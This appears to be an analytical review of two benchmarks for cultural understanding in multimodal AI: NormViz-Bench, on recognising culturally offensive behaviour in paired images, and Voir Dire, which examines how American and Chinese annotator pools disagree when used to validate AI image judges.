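For each norm, GPT-4o described a scene that shows the behaviour and a neutral scene with the same main object. For example, one scene might show chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice, and the other a person using them to reach for food. GPT-4o was told that viewers often can't detect a slight change in the number of items, so the koi plates are the kind of example it was supposed to avoid.

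The images came from three sources, with these shares of the final pairs:

- Generation (65.2%): Google's Imagen 3 made both images separately.
- Editing (27.6%): Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash changed one detail of a generated image, such as turning a red envelope yellow.
- Retrieval (7.2%): the researchers searched DataComp, a large collection of web images, and used the country codes in web addresses to find images from each country.

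An automatic score and GPT-4o then removed images that didn't match their descriptions. This left 8,456 candidate pairs.

### The human check

The researchers recruited 212 annotators from the 16 countries through Prolific. Each first had to label at least four out of five practice pairs correctly, and then judged 70 to 150 pairs from their own country. For each pair, they did three tasks:

- rate how well each image matched its description (good, partial or bad)
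- label each image as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral
- say whether both images concerned the same norm

Yerukola and colleagues kept a pair only if neither image was a bad match, a majority agreed on the label of each image, and the annotators confirmed that the norm was the same. They also removed pairs in which both images had the same label. This left 3,272 of the 8,456 candidates, or 39%.

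In NormViz, annotators decide each image's label, whereas in Dalle Street the label stayed the same whatever annotators answered. If Imagen 3 is prompted for an offensive gesture but produces a harmless one, annotators can label the image as harmless, and a model that agrees with them is scored as correct.

Annotators changed the pipeline's intended label in at least 14.6% of the final pairs. Every candidate pair was meant to combine a neutral image with a "Follow" or an "Avoid" image, but these pairs combine "Follow" with "Avoid".

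### Scoring both images together

A model scores a point only if it labels both images in a pair correctly. Yerukola and colleagues call the share of pairs labelled correctly "group accuracy", though "pair accuracy" is clearer here. *Winoground* (2022) had already scored images as a set, giving models two images and two captions and counting an item as correct only if the model matched them in every combination.

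Under pair accuracy, a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. A model that answered "Benign" every time would label 42.7% of single images correctly but would get no pairs right, because the two labels in a pair always differ. PaliGemma 2, a small Google model, apparently answered "Follow" every time and scored 0%.

A model that picks each label at random has a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or 11.1%, chance of getting both images right. "Follow" and "Benign" make up 63.7% of the pairs, so a model that never answers "Avoid" and chooses between the other two at random would score 0.637 × 1/4, or about 16%. Twelve of the 21 models scored less than that.

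The table shows pair accuracy for some of the better models. For the last two columns, the models received written descriptions.

| Model | Image only | Image and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0% | 30.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.6% | 28.1% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 23.5% | 37.2% |
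| Average of the top 12 | 18.5% | 27.5% | 32.4% |

These scores look worse than they are because a pair counts as correct only if both images are labelled correctly. A model that labels half of all single images correctly would get only about a quarter of the pairs right if its errors were unrelated. This accounts for much of the gap between single-image and pair scores, which Yerukola and colleagues suggest reflects a reliance on shallow associations.

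The results by label are more worrying. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of images with a given label that a model finds and how often it is right when it uses that label. On "Avoid", Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.8 out of 100, GPT-5.2 scored 17.9 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 13.8. Missing an offence can matter in practice, for example if an assistant suggests a clock as a present for a baby's birthday in China, where a clock may bring death to mind (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

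Yerukola and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble with the Global South. Kenya and India were the hardest countries: 17 of the 21 models scored below their own average on each. But 15 models also scored below their average on the United States, the same number as on China, Peru and Vietnam. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt were among the easier countries. The American result is based on only 92 pairs, compared with 410 for Vietnam.

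### Perception or knowledge?

A model can fail on the koi plates because it miscounts the fish or because it doesn't know what four means in Japan. To separate these causes, Yerukola and colleagues gave the models the text used to generate or find each image. Adding this text to the image raised average pair accuracy by 9 points, which they take as evidence that the models have trouble perceiving the image's contents. Removing the image raised accuracy by another 5 points, so the image seems to have interfered with the models' use of the description. Even then, the best score was 45.3%, and the researchers conclude that the models struggle most with judging whether a behaviour is appropriate, because they lack the cultural knowledge.

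Perception is plausibly part of the problem. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, the best model answered 20.5% of the questions about counting 3D blocks correctly, while people answered all of them correctly, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. But a description also singles out the relevant detail, and some of the gain may come from this hint. For example, "a pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice" leaves out the dozens of other details in a picture of a dinner that might matter.

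The remaining errors aren't all due to missing knowledge either. GPT-4o's descriptions specify what the images should show, while the correct labels record what people saw in them. If Imagen 3 drew a neutral scene badly and two annotators found it offensive, a model given only the description would reasonably answer "Benign" and be marked wrong. For such pairs the description makes the task harder, although Yerukola and colleagues call these tests generous upper bounds.

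A bigger problem is that the researchers don't report a human score, meaning how often one annotator's labels would match the majority's. Without it, we can't tell how far 45.3% is from what a well-informed Kenyan or Korean would get. The researchers could estimate this score from the existing data by comparing each annotator with the others who judged the same pair.

Text-only tests provide better evidence of a knowledge gap. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 situations, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various places. Four language models estimated each society's average rating of each situation. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did. For a typical situation,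 the correlation between the estimated and real averages across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33, although the models did better on kissing and flirting.

Three of those models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are newer than any model tested on NormViz-Bench. Nobody seems to have published NormViz-Bench results for newer models, so it isn't clear whether better vision has raised scores. Eriksson and colleagues also caution that their prompts may not have brought out everything the models had learned.

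### Training on NormViz-Train

Yerukola and colleagues also built NormViz-Train, a set of about 64,000 generated images with written explanations. The norms come from CANDLE, a database of cultural statements extracted from web pages, and GPT-4o removed those that matched norms in the benchmark. Stable Diffusion 3 generated the images, and no humans checked them.

Training on this set raised the pair accuracy of Qwen3-VL 4B from 14.9% to 27.7% and that of Qwen3-VL 8B from 19.6% to 26.7%. Both small models then scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash. The 4B model improved most on countries in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but its score on Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

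It isn't clear that the models learned much about norms. In a separate test, the researchers trained them on the benchmark's own norms, using new images. The 4B model reached 23.9% and the 8B model 26.7%, apparently compared with 23.2% and 24.5% after the same amount of ordinary training. The gains should have been much larger if missing knowledge were the main obstacle. Yerukola and colleagues infer that this kind of training isn't limited by a lack of information about the norms. That is hard to reconcile with their view that knowledge is the hardest barrier, unless the training was a poor way to teach it.

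Some of the gain probably came from learning how often to use each label. In the most successful version, 35% of the training images were "Follow", 50% "Benign" and 15% "Avoid", close to the benchmark's 39%, 43% and 18%. The 4B model's F1 score hardly changed for "Follow" (59.7 to 60.5) but rose from 41.3 to 62.6 for "Benign". Its score for "Avoid" also rose, from 12.1 to 29.8, so it learned something about offensive behaviour. Guessing in the right proportions can't explain a score of 27.7%, since even the best guesser would get only about 16%.

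### What the filter removes

The human check removed 61% of the candidate pairs, but the paper doesn't report how many failed each rule. By contrast, *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of exam questions in Urdu, reports that disagreement about the answer caused 51.9% of its exclusions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the data before and after an agreement filter removed 1,161 of 8,800 questions, and shows that the label frequencies changed.

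The reasons for discarding pairs matter because some discarded pairs contain useful evidence. A pair with a badly drawn hand is no loss. But if two of three Japanese annotators see nothing wrong with four koi on a plate, both images count as neutral, and the pair is discarded because its labels match. That pair would have been evidence that the norm is weaker than guidebooks suggest, or doesn't extend to fish on plates. Without such pairs, the benchmark can't detect a model that gives every superstition too much weight.

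The majority rule removes some contested norms and hides disagreement about others. It drops a pair if three annotators give three different labels, but keeps it if they split two to one, in which case the third person's view has no effect on the score. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that projects can also raise their agreement scores by removing annotators who disagree with the others. The qualifying test for NormViz-Bench may have done this to a small extent. The researchers chose practice pairs they considered unambiguous, but someone who doesn't share the usual view of a norm could still have failed.

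People who know a culture well may disagree about it more. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in five countries whether someone should follow a local custom or a personal preference, such as keeping their shoes on in a host's home. Agreement was lowest when people judged scenarios set in their own country. In-country annotators are still the right people to ask, but requiring them to agree may remove more of what they know than it would with outsiders.

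A norm can also hold in only part of a country. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) asked five people in each of five Indian regions about everyday customs. On 132 questions, at least four of the five people within each region agreed, but all five regions shared an answer on only 52 of these. For example, the usual harvest festival game was the bull-taming sport *jallikattu* in the south and kite flying in central India. The comparison was strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers, and five people is a small sample of a region. Still, if three annotators from Delhi label a picture of a southern custom as "Benign", they may be right for Delhi but wrong for Chennai. NormAd, the source of most of the norms, is among the six benchmarks that AlKhamissi and colleagues classify as assuming a consensus.

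Three people are also a small sample, even for a national norm. Suppose 60% of Japanese people would find the plate with four koi offensive and the rest neutral. The chance that at least two of three annotators call it offensive is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.65, so the label would be wrong about a third of the time. If 80% found it offensive, the label would still be wrong 10% of the time. Some labels may rest on just two people, because removing spam left 21,743 annotations, or 2.6 per candidate pair. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), a study of text, used only items with at least four annotations, since a single dissent among three may be a wrong click.

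The majority rule also does little to filter out noise. As with CUBE's three raters, annotators answering at random would often produce a majority. They would do so for both images in a pair 60% of the time, and the two majority labels would differ in two-thirds of those cases, so about 40% of pairs would pass the labelling rules by chance. The real annotators had passed a test and were surely not guessing, but a surviving pair is weaker evidence of a shared norm than the low survival rate suggests.

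### Does the filtering guard against the generator's biases?

Yerukola and colleagues write that their filtering "specifically guards against" biases from the AI generators. It does protect against one serious kind, in which an image's label is wrong because the generator drew the wrong thing. This largely solves the problem with Dalle Street's labels, where a model could score a point for making the same mistake as the generator.

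None of the three tasks concerned stereotypes. If Imagen 3 set every Kenyan greeting in front of a thatched hut, the images could all still pass by matching their descriptions, getting the right labels and showing the same norm. The annotators also saw only what remained after GPT-4o had filtered the norms for visibility and the images for quality. They could reject images but couldn't add a norm that GPT-4o had dropped or that Imagen 3 couldn't draw.

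The filter may also leave models related to the image generator with an advantage. Google systems made or edited the images in nearly 93% of the pairs, and a Google model came first. On images that Imagen 3 generated, Gemini 3 Flash averaged an F1 score of 58.4, more than 11 points ahead of the next model. On retrieved photographs, it scored 37.0 and came fifth, behind GPT-5.2 and three small open models.

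We would expect that pattern if Google's images favoured Google's model, but it doesn't prove that they did. The photographs make up only about 236 pairs, and several models from other companies also did much worse on them. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller Google model, scored 34.7 on the generated images and 31.0 on the photographs, so it had no obvious advantage. GPT-4o wrote all the descriptions and helped choose the images, yet it scored only 16.3% on the pairs.

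Research on text has found mixed evidence on whether models have an advantage on tests they generate. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that language models did better on translation tests they had generated, partly because each model's texts had a recognisable style. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), however, none of four model families came first on the test its own model had generated.

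Comparing generated images with photographs of the same scenes would be a fairer test. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark of moral judgments that uses generated images, made a similar comparison with 1,000 real images matched by caption and found that the ranking score changed by at most 0.01. The photographs in NormViz-Bench were not matched this way, so they may show harder norms or messier scenes. Researchers could stage photographs for many of the norms themselves, using simple props such as a bowl of rice and a pair of chopsticks.

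## Voir Dire: when annotators from two countries disagree

The labels in NormViz-Bench come only from people in the country shown. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed the same images to annotators from two countries. They study model judges, which are multimodal models that rate images in place of human annotators. Researchers usually validate a model judge by checking how closely its ratings match people's, and Lee and colleagues ask which people's ratings to use.

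For example, they write that Americans tend to associate convenience store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable. If Americans rate a picture of such a lunch 1.5 out of 5 on average and Chinese people rate it 4.5, no fact about the lunch settles who is right. A developer who merges the two groups gets an average of 3, which is far from both views, and a model judge that answers 3 will look perfect when scored against that average.

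### Matched images and two pools

Lee and colleagues named their benchmark Voir Dire, after the questioning of possible jurors to uncover bias before a trial. It has 626 images, half American and half mainland Chinese. Each half has 147 images of food and drink, 102 of architecture and symbols, and 64 of people and clothing. Every American image has a Chinese counterpart showing the same concept, such as a celebratory meal, and both come with the same question.

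Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image made all the images. Mukherjee and colleagues had generated images for Dalle Street to balance countries and concepts, but Lee and colleagues did so for experimental control. Two photographs of meals differ in lighting, composition and general quality, which affect how much people like a picture regardless of what it shows. Lee and colleagues kept the generator, image shape, lighting and style of composition the same within each pair so that only the cultural cue should differ.

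A generator may draw one country's food better than another's, even with the same settings. Lee and colleagues reply that such flaws would affect both groups' ratings in the same way. That is true of flaws everyone can see, but only people who know a dish would notice a wrong ingredient.

The disagreement doesn't seem to depend on the image generator, since it also appeared with real photographs. The researchers collected 30 pairs of photographs for concepts already in the benchmark and had five people from each country rate them. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.06, the same as for the matching generated images. The average gap between the groups was slightly smaller for the photographs (1.53 points against 1.72), but the difference was not statistically significant.

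Five annotators made up the US pool and five the Chinese pool. Each annotator answered four questions about every image:

- the opinion question that came with the image, on a five-point scale
- how Chinese or American the image is
- how subjective the opinion question is
- how likely someone from the other culture is to understand the reason for the answer

Three other people, all bicultural, wrote the opinion questions and dropped pairs that didn't suit the purpose. They rejected a picture of a cup of instant noodles because both sides gave it similar ratings. They also rejected a picture of a man with an American flag, a bald eagle and a red pickup truck. The question asked how proud he was of his culture, and the props made the answer obvious.

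### Agreement within the pools and between them

Krippendorff's alpha for the opinion question was 0.86 in the US pool and 0.74 in the Chinese pool, far above the 0.32 that *CulturalFrames* reported for ratings of how well images matched their prompts. The correlation between the two pools' average ratings was −0.12. The pools' ratings differed by an average of 1.77 points on the five-point scale, and by 2.89 points for Chinese food.

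Careless rating can't explain the disagreement. By the formula for averaging several annotators, an alpha of 0.86 gives the average of five annotators a reliability of 0.97, and an alpha of 0.74 gives 0.93. If the two pools had held the same views, their averages would have been almost perfectly correlated.

The two pools also agreed about which culture the images showed, but disagreed about how good or appropriate the things pictured were. On a scale from −2 (Chinese) to 2 (American), the US pool gave the American images an average of 1.61 and the Chinese images −1.51, while the Chinese pool gave them 1.70 and −1.68. A country-naming test like the one for Dalle Street would have shown no difference between the two pools.

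Much of the disagreement comes from each pool's general preference for images of its own country. The US pool rated American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, while the Chinese pool rated them 0.85 points lower. Within one category of images from one country, such as Chinese food, the correlation between the pools ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, so they agreed slightly about which images looked better. The overall correlation is negative only because the pools had opposite preferences between the two countries.

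The same preference helps explain the high alphas. Suppose five annotators agreed only that American images deserve 2.2 points more, and their ratings otherwise varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.7. Alpha would still be about 0.7. The US pool's alpha of 0.86 is therefore good evidence of a shared view, but part of that view may be just a general preference for American images. Separate alphas for the American and the Chinese images would show how far each pool agreed about individual pictures.

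High agreement within a pool doesn't show that the shared view is correct. If Lee and colleagues had hired only the US pool, its alpha of 0.86 would have passed the usual threshold for firm conclusions (0.80), and its averages would have looked like a sound answer key. The Chinese pool would have passed Krippendorff's lower threshold with a completely different key. The benchmarks whose annotators all come from the country shown can't reveal such a disagreement, because they have no second pool.

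Model judges can agree for bad reasons too. Seo found that two small models chose the same image for 59 of 300 prompts, and that these images had lower average human ratings than random choices would have. Both models favoured images shown early, which partly explains their agreement.

### Is this pattern common?

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) recommends comparing agreement within a group with agreement between that group and everyone else. If both are high, most people agree on the answer, and if both are low, people disagree regardless of group. Only high agreement within groups with low agreement between them suggests that the groups see things differently, and that is the pattern in Voir Dire.

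Group differences were much weaker in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study in which 637 people of different ages, genders and ethnicities rated how harmful 1,000 generated images were. Overall agreement was only 0.24, and most group differences were small. For example, if one woman and one man rated the same image, the woman had a 55% chance of giving the higher score, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Members of most groups agreed with each other about as much as with outsiders, though young Black raters agreed with each other noticeably more than with other people.

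The two studies aren't directly comparable. Rastogi and colleagues chose images that had divided trained safety raters, which lowers agreement within every group. Lee and colleagues looked for questions that would divide two countries, and their pools were small and similar in age. Still, the larger study is a reason not to expect such a clean split whenever people from different backgrounds rate images.

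*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) compared more countries, using text. Five people in each of 12 countries judged whether an AI system in a short scene was behaving badly, for instance by stereotyping someone. The majority answer was the same in every country for only one of 11 questions. This is weaker evidence of cultural difference than it seems, because majorities of five vary a lot by chance. Even if 80% of people in every country would say yes to a question, all 12 majorities would be yes only 49% of the time. The four questions on which some countries' majorities said yes and others' said no are better evidence. The scenes also differed between countries, because a language model had adapted them to local settings. In Voir Dire, both pools rated the same images, so differences in the material can't explain the result.

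### Six models as judges

Lee and colleagues tested six models from 2025 and early 2026, three from US companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). Each model rated every image under ten versions of the prompt, in English or Chinese, with or without an instruction to answer as an American or a Chinese person.

Across all images and prompts, the models' ratings differed from the Chinese pool's average by 1.03 points and from the US pool's by 1.37. The table breaks this down by the country shown.

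| Images | Gap between the two pools | Models' error against the US pool | Models' error against the Chinese pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1.38 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 2.16 | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On each half of the images, the models were closer to the annotators from the country shown. The difference was much larger for the Chinese images, especially those of food, so the models were closer to the Chinese annotators overall.

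The most obvious reason is that the models rarely gave low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2, depending on the model. Even on the 213 images that the US pool rated 2 or less on average, the models gave a 1 or a 2 at most 24% of the time. They also rated American images only 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones.

None of the models matched either pool well. The best agreement between a model and a pool was a weighted kappa of 0.27. Agreement between the two pools was below zero on the same measure, so a model can agree with one pool more than the pools agree with each other and still be a poor judge for both.

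### Compressed scores or a cultural lean?

A judge model can end up closer to one pool without having any cultural view. Suppose the US pool gives a Chinese dish 1.5 and the Chinese pool gives it 4. A judge that answers 4 to everything is 2.5 points from the US pool and matches the Chinese pool exactly, even though it hasn't used the picture. This is compressed use of the scale, which Lee and colleagues treat as a calibration failure. They call a cultural lean an orientation failure, where the judge's ratings still follow one pool's view after the compression has been corrected.

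Compression and a lean need different remedies. Developers might fix compression by stretching a judge's scores to cover the whole scale, but this wouldn't remove a lean, because the same pictures would still score higher.

Score compression is also common in tasks that don't involve culture. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score drawings of clocks, which doctors use to screen for dementia, from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and gave a 5 to only 22% of the drawings that deserved one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that models rating text tend to give high scores in a narrow range, because most answers look good when seen alone. The models in Voir Dire mainly avoided the bottom of the scale, so they behaved more like the text raters than the clock raters.

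Lee and colleagues tested whether the models' ratings of Chinese images leaned toward one country's annotators by placing them on a scale from −1 (the Chinese pool's average) to 1 (the US pool's average). The models were at −0.35, closer to the Chinese average. Telling them to answer as an American moved them to −0.20, and only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching 0.13. The researchers conclude that compression can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction reduced the lean but didn't remove it.

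This doesn't quite follow. Even with the most effective American instruction, the models gave a 1 or 2 to only 22% to 27% of the images the US pool had rated that low. Most of the compression persisted and could explain the remaining distance.

The correlations are better evidence of a lean, because a correlation doesn't change if a judge adds a point to every rating or shrinks them all by the same proportion. Averaged over the prompts, each of the six models correlated more strongly with the Chinese pool than with the US pool, but the researchers give only the direction of this difference, so the lean may be small. It would also help to know how a judge that always answers 4 would score, since a model that did no better against the Chinese pool would have shown no sign of sharing those annotators' views.

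The models' country of origin made little difference. On the Chinese images, both groups of models were closer to the Chinese pool. Across all the images, models from Chinese companies leaned about 0.1 points further towards it, but the correlations did not differ significantly. With three models from each country, even a clear gap could come from a single unusual model.

### Personas and example ratings

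Telling the models to answer as a person from a particular country helped. When the persona matched the country in the image, the models' average error against that country's pool was 0.81, compared with 1.09 for the other persona. But even the best combination of model and prompt was 1.26 points from the US pool on Chinese images, compared with 0.68 from the Chinese pool. Switching between English and Chinese or adding details to the persona, such as an age and favourite social media, made almost no difference.

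The researchers also showed each model five rated images, one for each rating from 1 to 5, before it judged a new one. Although the examples included a 1, the share of Chinese images that received a 1 or a 2 stayed the same or fell slightly, from 12.7% to as little as 10.9%, while the share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points. The models moved further towards the Chinese pool, from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44.

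Examples from US annotators moved the models towards the Chinese pool nearly as much as examples from Chinese annotators did. If the models had been learning a culture's preferences, the two sets should have had different effects. The simpler explanation is that any examples made the models give higher ratings, which on Chinese images automatically brings them closer to the Chinese pool.

Zhang and colleagues found partly similar results with clock drawings. With 30 scored examples, GPT-5 recognised 52% of the best drawings, up from 22%, but its accuracy on the worst rose only from 35% to 41%. Examples seem to increase models' use of the top of a scale more than the bottom.

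### How far the result reaches

The direction of the lean depends on which images the researchers chose. They looked for questions likely to divide the two pools, and on the Chinese images the US pool usually gave the low ratings. In a set where the Chinese pool gave the lower ratings, the same generous judges would seem to lean toward the US pool. Lee and colleagues accept that the direction is specific to their set.

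Their photographs give a different result. The models were 0.18 points closer to the Chinese pool on the 30 Chinese photographs and 0.39 points closer to the US pool on the 30 American ones, so on average they leaned slightly towards the US pool. The sample is small, but given this result, the study is not evidence that AI judges in general favour Chinese taste.

The same models can look harsh when compared with other groups of annotators, because whether a model looks generous depends on how strict the people are. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, asked 19 people from five African communities to score, from 0 to 100, AI-generated picture stories about living with diabetes. GPT-5.5 and a version of Kimi K2.6 were among the five model judges. For stories about the Xichangana community in Mozambique, people gave an average of 24.5, and the models' scores were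 35 to 45 points higher. One participant had objected that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. For stories about the Kikuyu in Kenya, GPT-5.5 and Kimi gave scores 14 to 16 points lower than people did. Models may still often be generous. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five model judges were more lenient than human experts.

The researchers dropped pairs that both sides rated alike, which lowers the correlation between the pools. The figure of −0.12 therefore doesn't measure how much Americans and Chinese people disagree about pictures of food or clothes in general. The photographs have the same problem, because they show concepts from the same selection. Even within the benchmark, the pools broadly agreed on 42% of the images. Both gave 227 images an average of at least 4 and 39 images an average of 2 or less.

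The researchers recruited the ten annotators, aged 24 to 30, through university social media groups. Each annotator had to identify with the culture, speak its language and spend at least ten hours a week on its social media, but the published criteria don't require them to have grown up or to live in the country. Lee and colleagues chose bicultural people so that both pools would recognise the images, and they think this probably reduced the disagreement. The narrow age range probably made each pool more uniform, since ratings in *CulturalFrames* differed between age groups. Five older people from rural Sichuan might disagree with this Chinese pool almost as much as the Americans did.

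### Results for each pool

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each pool separately. Suppose one judge has an average error of 0.5 against Americans and 2.0 against Chinese people, while another has an error of 1.25 against both. Both judges average 1.25, but a company choosing pictures for American customers should prefer the first judge, which would be a very bad choice for customers in China.

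Researchers who report results separately for each pool still have to choose which pools to include. People from one country can also disagree, as the Swiss group did over Bavarian lederhosen in the workshops by Kiden and colleagues, and nobody can recruit a pool for every community. The most practical choice is probably to start with the people who will see the pictures, and to split a pool when its members disagree in a consistent way.

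Researchers could also let annotators mark every rating they would accept. Someone who knows both American and Chinese convenience stores could then mark both a 2 and a 4 for the same lunch. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) suggest this approach in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, pointing out that annotators usually have to pick one rating even when they find several reasonable. In their test on toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a model judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.
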